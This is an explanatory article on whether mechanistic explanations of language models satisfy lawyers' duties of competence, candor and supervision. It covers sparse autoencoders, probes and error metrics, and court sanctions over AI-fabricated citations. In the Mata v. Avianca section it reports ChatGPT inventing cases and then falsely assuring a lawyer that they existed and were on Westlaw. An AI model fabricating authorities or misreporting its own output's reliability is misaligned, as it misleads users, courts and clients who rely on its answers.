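# Can mechanistic explanations of AI meet a lawyer's professional duties?

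## What lawyers owe, and what a mechanistic explanation is

Lawyers in the United States now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research the law and draft court papers. These models sometimes produce fabricated citations, which refer to court decisions that do not exist or combine the name of one case with the volume and page number where another is published. Judges have sanctioned many lawyers who filed such citations, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

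Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's output by the internal parts and steps that produced it. Whether such an explanation is what a careful lawyer needs before relying on a model depends on the wording of the lawyer's duties, most of which predate these tools, and on how much researchers can establish about the model's internal workings.

### The duties

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which are not binding by themselves. States adopt their own versions, usually with changes, and can suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them. Numbered comments follow each rule but add no obligations, according to the introductory note reprinted in the American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*.

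Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Under comment 8, lawyers should keep up with changes in the law and its practice, including the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The ABA added the technology language in 2012, and LawSites' *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* reports how many jurisdictions have adopted it. A lawyer can know that one in fifty of the cases a tool cites is invented without knowing why, and the comment's wording leaves open whether understanding the "risks" includes understanding their cause.

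Rule 1.4, on communication, requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed, consult the client about how to pursue the client's aims, and explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. "Explain" here means explaining the case to a layperson who has to make a decision, which is very different from explaining a neural network.

Rule 3.3, which governs candor to the court, forbids lawyers to tell a tribunal anything about the facts or the law that they know to be false, or knowingly to leave uncorrected a material false statement they made earlier. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* uses the ABA's wording. A lawyer who cites an invented case in good faith has not knowingly made a false statement, but must correct the error after learning the truth. A comment published by the D.C. Bar adds that when lawyers make assertions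 of their own, such as in an affidavit, they must know the assertion to be true or believe it after "a reasonably diligent inquiry".

Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules of professional conduct. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the supervision of nonlawyers. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place "giving reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. A direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the conduct is compatible. Under paragraph (c) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is responsible for what a nonlawyer did if the lawyer ordered or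 knowingly ratified it, or if the lawyer was a partner or supervisor who knew of it in time to limit the harm and took no reasonable action.

Rule 5.3 refers to a "person", so it applies to software only by analogy. The analogy is fair. Under a comment to the rule, as the North Dakota Courts print it, supervisors should take into account that nonlawyers have no legal training and face no professional discipline, which is also true of software. Bar associations have accepted the analogy. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026, cover nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems in a single guideline on supervision.

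Regulators usually say that AI does not change lawyers' duties. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* takes this position, citing the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 for the point that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. In January 2026, Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to write AI into its conduct rules, but the change was small. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the state's supreme court brought comment 8 into line with the ABA's, added a comment listing the rules that AI can implicate, and added a note that lawyers who use technology may have to answer for violations that result. The new comment also states that relying on technology does not reduce the duty of independent judgment. A New York City Bar committee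 has gone further and called for a national framework inside the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Neither the rules above nor Colorado's additions mention the inner workings of a tool.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is a rule of court, separate from the ethics codes. It requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading and written motion if the party has a lawyer (*Rules and Laws for Civil Actions*, 2025). By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law, that its factual contentions have evidentiary support or likely will after further investigation, and that its denials also have a basis. The lawyer certifies this to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed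 after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The certification also covers "later advocating" the paper. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about any of this.

That inquiry covers the paper and its contentions. The lawyer does not certify how the draft was produced, whether by a junior associate or a model, though this may well affect how much inquiry is reasonable. Rule 11 also does not explicitly require that cited cases exist, and a legal argument can be sound even when the case cited for it is imaginary. In *Rules Suggestion*, an email to the rules committee, Barksdale (2026), a federal judge, proposed an addition to deal with generative AI that would have lawyers certify that their legal authorities exist. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative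 AI* described the proposal as pending before the advisory committee on civil rules.

### Discipline, sanctions and malpractice

One bad filing can get a lawyer into trouble in separate places, and the tests differ.

The state disciplines lawyers for breaching the conduct rules, and this discipline can end a career. Under the Model Rules' note on scope, in the American Inns of Court excerpts, disciplinary bodies judge conduct on the facts as they stood at the time and set the penalty according to factors such as wilfulness, seriousness and earlier violations.

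The judge in the case imposes court sanctions. Rule 11 limits them to what is enough to deter the lawyer from repeating the conduct and others in a similar position from doing the same. A sanction can be an order to do something, a penalty paid to the court or, on an opponent's motion, payment of that opponent's legal fees. The opponent must serve the motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it, so that the lawyer can withdraw or correct the paper. A judge acting without a motion gives no such grace period, but must order the lawyer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. The law firm is jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional.

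In a malpractice claim, the client seeks money and generally has to prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of care and that this caused a loss. Breaking a conduct rule does not by itself give the client a claim, although under the Model Rules it may be evidence of breach. Conversely, a lawyer's error can be malpractice without violating the ethical duty, according to a passage quoted in Lawyers Mutual's *Competence is the Cornerstone for Success*.

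Even a single judge may treat breach and penalty as separate questions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

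### How a model writes, and how it invents a case

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

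Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. They then train it further to make its answers more useful. The basic loop does not include a check against a list of real cases.

Citations are among the worst things to produce this way. They follow a rigid pattern (two names around a "v.", a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, a year), and a model can learn that pattern far better than it learns the individual cases. When prompted for a decision on a narrow point, it may produce likely party names, then a volume number in the right range, then a likely reporter. Each token is a reasonable continuation of the text before it, but the resulting citation refers to no real case. The model produces genuine citations by the same procedure, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the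 text alone.

Vendors of legal tools connect the model to a search engine and give it real opinions to work from. This should help, but the model still writes its answer token by token and can cite a real case for a proposition it does not support. Colorado Lawyer notes that researchers have found errors, including hallucinations, even in systems built for lawyers.

### Looking inside

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. These numbers are its activations, and each list is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries. Not every entry stands for one thing, because models pack more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. A single neuron therefore responds to several unrelated concepts.

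Researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the activations that tend to be active when some recognisable concept is present. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a description in ordinary language, such as "Byzantine Empire". They call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of one concept. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis that somebody attaches afterwards, and it can be wrong.

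The usual instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, which with the common choice of ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) is:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

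The first equation is the encoder. It turns the activations into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of feature strengths. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from that list, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one feature. Training minimises a loss with two parts, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used in an early application to language models:

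$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths and so penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty. Take an activation vector (3, 1) and suppose that one feature points along each axis. Using both, at strengths 3 and 1, rebuilds the vector exactly and gives a penalty of $4\lambda$. Using only the first leaves a squared error of 1 and gives a penalty of $3\lambda$, for a total of $1 + 3\lambda$. Using both features gives the lower total if $\lambda$ is below 1, and using only the first does if $\lambda$ is above 1. Without the penalty, an encoder with more features than dimensions could simply copy its input, which would make the exercise pointless.

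Sparsity makes a reconstruction of the model's activations less accurate, and researchers can measure the loss. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes replacing the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. An explanation built from features describes the reconstruction, so it omits anything the reconstruction misses.

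Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They may also intervene, changing an activation to see how the output changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions both approaches. In a well-known intervention, researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and the chatbot began mentioning the bridge in its answers. Researchers have also reported features such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

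If the concept is known in advance there is a simpler instrument, the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, say real and invented citations, and fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for the invented ones and near 0 for the real ones. The formula is a sigmoid of a weighted sum. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

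Simple methods compare well with sparse autoencoders on questions of this kind. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation with 113 yes-or-no tasks, in which classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the raw activations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including just prompting a language model with the question. Peng and colleagues attribute this, plausibly, to the autoencoder's reconstruction holding less information than the original activations. They argue that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody can name the concept beforehand, for instance in finding out what biases a model's outputs. A lawyer who asks "Is this citation invented?" can already name the concept, so on this evidence a probe on the raw activations is the better place to start.

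A working probe shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers need interventions to show that the model uses it. When they can trace how several features affect one another and together carry out a computation, they have a circuit, which comes closest to a full mechanistic explanation. A probe is a detector that reads the model's activations, and a lawyer would have to ask how often it is wrong, as with any other detector.

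### Measuring error

Suppose a detector scores ten citations, with a higher score meaning "more likely invented". Four are invented and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six real ones score 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05. The detector flags every citation that scores above a threshold the user chooses. Recall ($R$) is the share of invented citations that it flags. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged citations that are invented. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

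| Threshold | Flags | Invented among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

F1 is the same in both rows, but a lawyer would prefer the lower threshold. It means wasting a few minutes looking up four real cases, while the higher threshold lets an invented case reach a judge.

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen invented citation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the invented citation scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.79.

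Precision also depends on how common invented citations are, so it is easy to misread. At the 0.5 threshold, this detector flags a third of the real citations. In a set of a hundred citations with one invented, it would raise about 33 false alarms and its precision would drop to roughly 2 per cent, with recall and AUC unchanged.

### Checking the work and testing the tool

Behavioural verification means judging an AI by its outputs, and it takes two forms. An output check covers a single piece of work. For example, the lawyer looks up every case cited in a brief and reads it to see whether it supports the point. A tool test measures the tool's error rate on a sample of tasks with known answers.

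Testing a tool and checking its individual outputs are not substitutes for each other. If a test finds that 1 per cent of a tool's citations are invented, and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation. The test cannot show which citations are invented. In a lawsuit with a million documents to sort, nobody can check every decision the software makes, so lawyers have to rely mostly on the measured error rate.

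A test of a tool is only as good as its sample. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that testing is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all, and a system can pass its tests and then fail on something new. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When a label saying "phone" was stuck on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They write that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness, but that a study of the model's insides found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the failure easy to explain and to predict in other images.

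It is a good argument for developers, but the label trick is a test of outputs, and anyone who had thought of it could have run it. The internal study gave a reason to try it and some idea of how far the problem would extend. Kästner and Crook also cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, under which human overseers of high-risk systems were to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. Comment 8 is the closest equivalent for American lawyers, and it is milder. Testing a tool can also measure its capacities and limitations, at least in part.

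### Three questions for every case

*Is this output correct?* Rule 11 and Rule 3.3 raise this question because both apply to a particular filing and the statements in it. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists and read the opinion to see whether it supports the argument. A signal from inside the model could at most give a probability that a citation is invented. That might help a lawyer decide which citations to check first, but it would be an odd substitute for a lookup that takes a minute.

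The question *Is this tool reliable for this task?* falls under competence and supervision. "Reasonable assurance" under Rule 5.3 concerns conduct in general, and the obvious evidence for it is an error rate on similar work. Internal evidence is most likely to help with this question. For example, if researchers found a circuit through which a document-sorting tool relied on something irrelevant, such as the typeface, a firm would have a reason to distrust the tool, and a test sample might never have revealed it.

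*Who answers for the result?* The lawyer who signed, the partner who supervised and the firm answer for it. Evidence about a model's circuits or error rate does not change who signed. Evidence from inside the model could still affect the outcome, and not always in the lawyer's favour, because a partner's or supervisor's responsibility under Rule 5.3(c) can depend on what that person knew and when. If a supervising lawyer saw a tool's warning that a citation was probably invented and filed the brief anyway, the warning would be evidence against that lawyer.

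## Mata v. Avianca and the duty to check citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers answered that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. They cited decisions in support, at least six of which ChatGPT had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge Castel (2023) pieced together how this happened from sworn testimony and a record of one lawyer's chats with ChatGPT.

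### How the invented cases reached the court

Steven Schwartz did the legal work, but he was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. Their firm mostly handled state cases, and its research service gave it limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a "super search engine".

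Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled [paused] by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. It replied with general statements and no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". Because the prompts fixed the conclusion in advance, the most likely continuation was a decision that agreed with it, whether or not one existed.

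Schwartz had only excerpts of the decisions and quoted from them. LoDuca checked the draft for flow and grammar but read none of the cases. He filed it on 1 March 2023 with a declaration that its contents were true.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. In April Castel, who had also searched for the cases without finding them, ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by claiming to be on vacation, though Schwartz was the one away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. LoDuca attached more excerpts from ChatGPT, which the affidavit attributed to an unnamed "online database", and stated that he had been unable to locate one of the cases.

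The excerpts were poor forgeries. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its docket number and place in the law reports belonged to two other cases, and one of its three listed judges sat on a different appeals court. It began as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and became Anish Varghese's claim over an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

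Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real. It had produced these answers in the same way as the cases, so they were no further evidence that the cases existed.

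### What Castel punished

Judge Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Castel had raised sanctions without a motion from Avianca. In that situation, circuit law requires subjective bad faith, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Bad faith includes "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it.

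LoDuca met the test by signing the March filing after no inquiry and by swearing to the April affidavit with no basis. His lie about being on vacation was further evidence. Schwartz's violation was the April affidavit, because he had searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and not said so. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable". Schwartz had also sworn that ChatGPT only "supplemented" his research, when it was the sole source of his substantive arguments. He gave two different accounts of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In May he offered undated screenshots of the exchange as proof that ChatGPT had misled him, but in June he said that it had confirmed a suspicion he already held.

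Castel wrote that if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or the April orders, "the record now would look quite different". He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Avianca had not asked for its costs. Castel kept the penalty low partly because the lawyers had clean records, had not profited and were sincerely embarrassed, and because the firm had already arranged training.

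### The rule on appeal

In January 2024 the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Castel's, took up the same problem in *Park v. Kim*. Jae Lee, a lawyer appealing the dismissal of a medical malpractice suit, had cited a decision that ChatGPT made up. She told the judges that she had "encountered difficulties in locating a relevant case", according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case*. The law blog Internet Cases quotes their holding that attorneys must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" behind their arguments. NDNY-FCBA's *Second Circuit Indicates That Rule 11 Covers Relying on Generative AI* explains that the judges saw no need for a special rule on AI, since any licensed attorney should know that submissions must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's Grievance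 Panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*.

*Park* gave Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" a concrete minimum. Lawyers must read the cases they cite, which also confirms that the cases exist.

The California Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion in September 2025 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* recounts that the lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and then checked the text for mistakes with the chatbots Claude, Gemini and Grok. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The court said that no court paper should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible attorney "has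 not personally read and verified" (reprinted in SoCal Appellate's *AI sanctions reach CA*, 2025). Mostafavi argued that he had not known AI could fabricate authority, but the court rejected the argument, according to TDCAA's *October 3, 2025* (2025). The court ordered him to pay $10,000. It awarded his opponents nothing because they had not noticed the fabrications either until the court raised them.

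Only a few of the cases cited in *Noland* were made up. Most of the false quotations were attributed to real decisions, so searching for the case names would not have exposed them. Judges now check citations against the opinions themselves. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge went through a lawyer's citations one at a time and found that a quoted phrase appeared nowhere in the opinion cited for it and that another opinion did not involve the issue in dispute.

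Correcting such errors also means going back to the cited cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* who admitted that an AI tool had revised a brief and that nobody had verified its citations. The lawyer filed a corrected version the day after opponents complained, but it removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases.

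Florida's court rules now explicitly require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Barksdale has proposed a similar requirement for federal Rule 11.

### Heavier penalties

Judge Failla, who sits on the same court as Castel, issued the harshest of these orders in February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. It concerned Steven Feldman, a lawyer for a company accused of trademark infringement. Of the 60 cases in Feldman's first brief, 14 did not exist. When Failla demanded an explanation, his response attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case. He then submitted another brief with another invented case. Feldman had found his cases through Google without reading them, and had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs.

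Failla entered a default judgment, so Feldman's client lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. The client's remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out. Failla also allowed the co-defendant's lawyer who had exposed the errors to claim fees. In autumn 2026, a New York federal judge who had ended a case over false AI citations ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the attorney had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The details match *Flycatcher*.

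Other orders from that autumn vary widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts found fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings by a California attorney in an insurance dispute. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony. A lawyer would have to check such testimony against the trial record, since no case law database would contain it. The Delaware fines of $3,000 that Law360 described were smaller than the penalty in *Mata*.

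The worst outcomes have become much worse since 2023, but courts still impose small fines. Whether lawyers repeat the conduct or are evasive about it seems to explain the difference in severity better than the number of invented cases they cite.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

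The database covers dozens of countries and includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Most entries involve fake citations, though some concern other invented material, and in some the use of AI is only implied. The database leaves out fabrications that no judge noticed. According to Charlotin's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it does not attempt to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court papers.

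The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions to the latest quarters. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which with the earlier 712 makes 2,102, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions during the year.

### Would an accurate explanation have made the filing comply?

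Suppose Schwartz had a complete and correct account of how the model produced each citation, including which features were active, how they led to the name "Varghese", and why the volume number was 925.

A mechanistic account might have shown that the model built the citation from the general pattern of case citations, without recalling a particular case. Schwartz would then have known that *Varghese* was probably imaginary, and filing it anyway would have brought him closer to knowingly making a false statement, which Rule 3.3 prohibits. The account could have helped only by persuading him to remove the citation. He already had a similar warning, because he had searched for the case and found nothing.

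A mechanistic explanation might instead have shown that the model was recalling a real decision. That would make it more likely that the case existed, but even a perfect account of the recall would not show what the case decided or whether it supported the legal argument. *Varghese* cited several real decisions, with their correct names and numbers, for points that do not appear in them. For example, it cited *In re Rimstat*, which concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct, as authority on bankruptcy. Schwartz's own brief had the same fault. Castel found that only one of the real authorities in it fully supported the point it was cited for, and one more did so in part.

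*Park* and *Noland* require the lawyer to read the authority, and no explanation of the model replaces that reading. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sufficiently dependable signal inside the model might be enough to check that a case exists.

Failla came close to deciding the point. Even if she believed every word of Feldman's explanation, she wrote, "he would still have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them". Feldman was explaining his research routine, but the same reasoning applies to an explanation of a model's activations. The Eleventh Circuit took a similar view in July 2026 of a brief with two non-existent opinions and at least five non-existent quotations. The judges suspected AI, but they expected accurate work even if the lawyer had made up the citations himself, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake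 citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

### Good faith and the size of the sanction

An explanation of how the model works is more likely to matter when a court assesses the lawyer's state of mind. If a judge in the Second Circuit considers sanctions without a motion, bad faith determines both whether the judge can impose a sanction and how severe it is.

Castel distinguished *Mata* from an earlier case, *Braun*, in which a lawyer escaped sanctions because he had no reason to suspect that his client's signed verification and his firm's files were false. A lawyer who honestly but wrongly concluded from internal evidence, before filing, that the citations were genuine could try the same defence. Relying on that evidence would have been a poor inquiry, but LoDuca's bad faith rested partly on his having made no inquiry at all. The defence would have stopped working two weeks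 later, when Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases.

Understanding the model can also hurt the lawyer. Failla found that Feldman either knew or was aware of a high probability that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations, and this supported the finding of bad faith. Conscious avoidance is easier to prove against a lawyer who can explain why models invent cases and still doesn't look up the citations.

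A mechanistic explanation produced only after the filing explains how ChatGPT produced its output, but Judge Castel was trying to establish what Schwartz had done. He needed to know when Schwartz began to doubt the cases, so a date on the screenshots would have been more useful to him than a diagram of the model's circuits.

In deciding whether to end the case, Failla considered bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether the lawyer had corrected the errors, and the risk of repetition. A technical explanation might bear on the risk of repetition if it led the lawyer to change how he worked. A credible plan to read every case would serve the same purpose.

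None of these orders reduced a sanction because a lawyer had explained how the tool worked, though there may be one that did among more than 2,300 decisions. The explanations that affected the judges were about the lawyer's own conduct, and they mostly made things worse. Schwartz's shifting story supported the finding of bad faith, and Failla found Feldman's account of his research incoherent. The lawyer before the Eleventh Circuit would not say how the citations had got into the brief. The judges criticised his "lack of forthcoming candor", made him pay fees and referred him for possible discipline.

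The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) discusses a declaration that offers a more sympathetic explanation. The lawyer knew that AI could hallucinate and that his firm banned it for research and drafting, but he thought he was editing and did not connect that with the risk or the ban. The Volokh Conspiracy finds this plausible, since hallucinations can appear in edited text too. If a judge accepted the explanation, it would be evidence of an honest mistake, but the lawyer would still have had a duty to read the cases.

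## Johnson v. Dunn, Withers v. City of Aberdeen and the duty to supervise

In a law firm, the lawyer who signs a brief often did not find the cases it cites, because colleagues drafted parts of it. The federal orders in Johnson v. Dunn (Alabama, 2025) and Withers v. City of Aberdeen (Mississippi, 2026) concern fabricated citations in filings that several people had worked on. Both judges had to decide how far each lawyer was responsible for work that a colleague had done with AI.

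### The partner who used ChatGPT

Frankie Johnson, an Alabama prisoner, sued Jefferson Dunn, a former head of the state's prison system. The law firm Butler Snow defended Dunn. It had received more than $40 million from the state since 2020, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and produce documents. Johnson's lawyers objected that some of the citations looked invented, and Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama could not find the cases either. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), she traced five false citations to one partner.

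William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases on two routine points, including that general objections to a request for evidence carry no weight. He added the results without looking any of them up. Cranford proofread the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He approved the second within about fifteen minutes, after looking mainly at the facts and the headings. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

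Cranford told Manasco that he did not usually check citations his supervisors added. Lunsford explained that in their group whoever added an authority vouched for it, and that most additions came from the group's earlier briefs. Rule 5.1 puts the duty of supervision on senior lawyers, but here a supervisor introduced the error and nobody was responsible for catching it.

In June 2023, Butler Snow emailed all its lawyers a warning that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and still be wholly inaccurate. The firm's policy required lawyers to get written permission from their practice group leader before using the technology for research, and to check every result by traditional means. Reeves should therefore have asked Lunsford, his practice group leader, but Lunsford had never received such a request. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restriction.

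Manasco could not apply Rule 11, because it excludes motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. She also doubted that Rule 3.3 applied, since it forbids only knowing misstatements. She therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over the lawyers who appear before it. In the Eleventh Circuit, sanctions under that authority require bad faith or equivalent conduct, and she found that all three lawyers met this standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and from his own firm. Cranford could have exposed the problem with a spot check. Lunsford had neither verified the motions nor asked anyone else to, and when Manasco demanded an explanation, he first tried to get out of attending the hearing.

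She publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at the firm. She imposed no fines, because the number of similar cases had persuaded her that fines were not working.

Manasco did not sanction Daniel Chism or Lynette Potter, although their names appeared in the signature blocks. Chism had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them, and Cranford had added Potter's name by mistake. Lunsford, by contrast, routinely let Cranford use his name. Manasco also released the firm, finding that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct and strengthened its precautions afterwards.

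Butler Snow had asked for leniency partly because real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and gave no credit for it, since leniency would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion to use AI without checking. Her answer also matters for testing research tools, because a test that scored only the legal propositions would have passed ChatGPT on both of Reeves's questions, although its citations were false.

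### Invented cases on both sides

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lets out-of-state lawyers appear only alongside a resident attorney. Judge Sharion Aycock found invented cases in both sides' briefs, four in the city's and two in Withers's. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026, she sanctioned all four lawyers.

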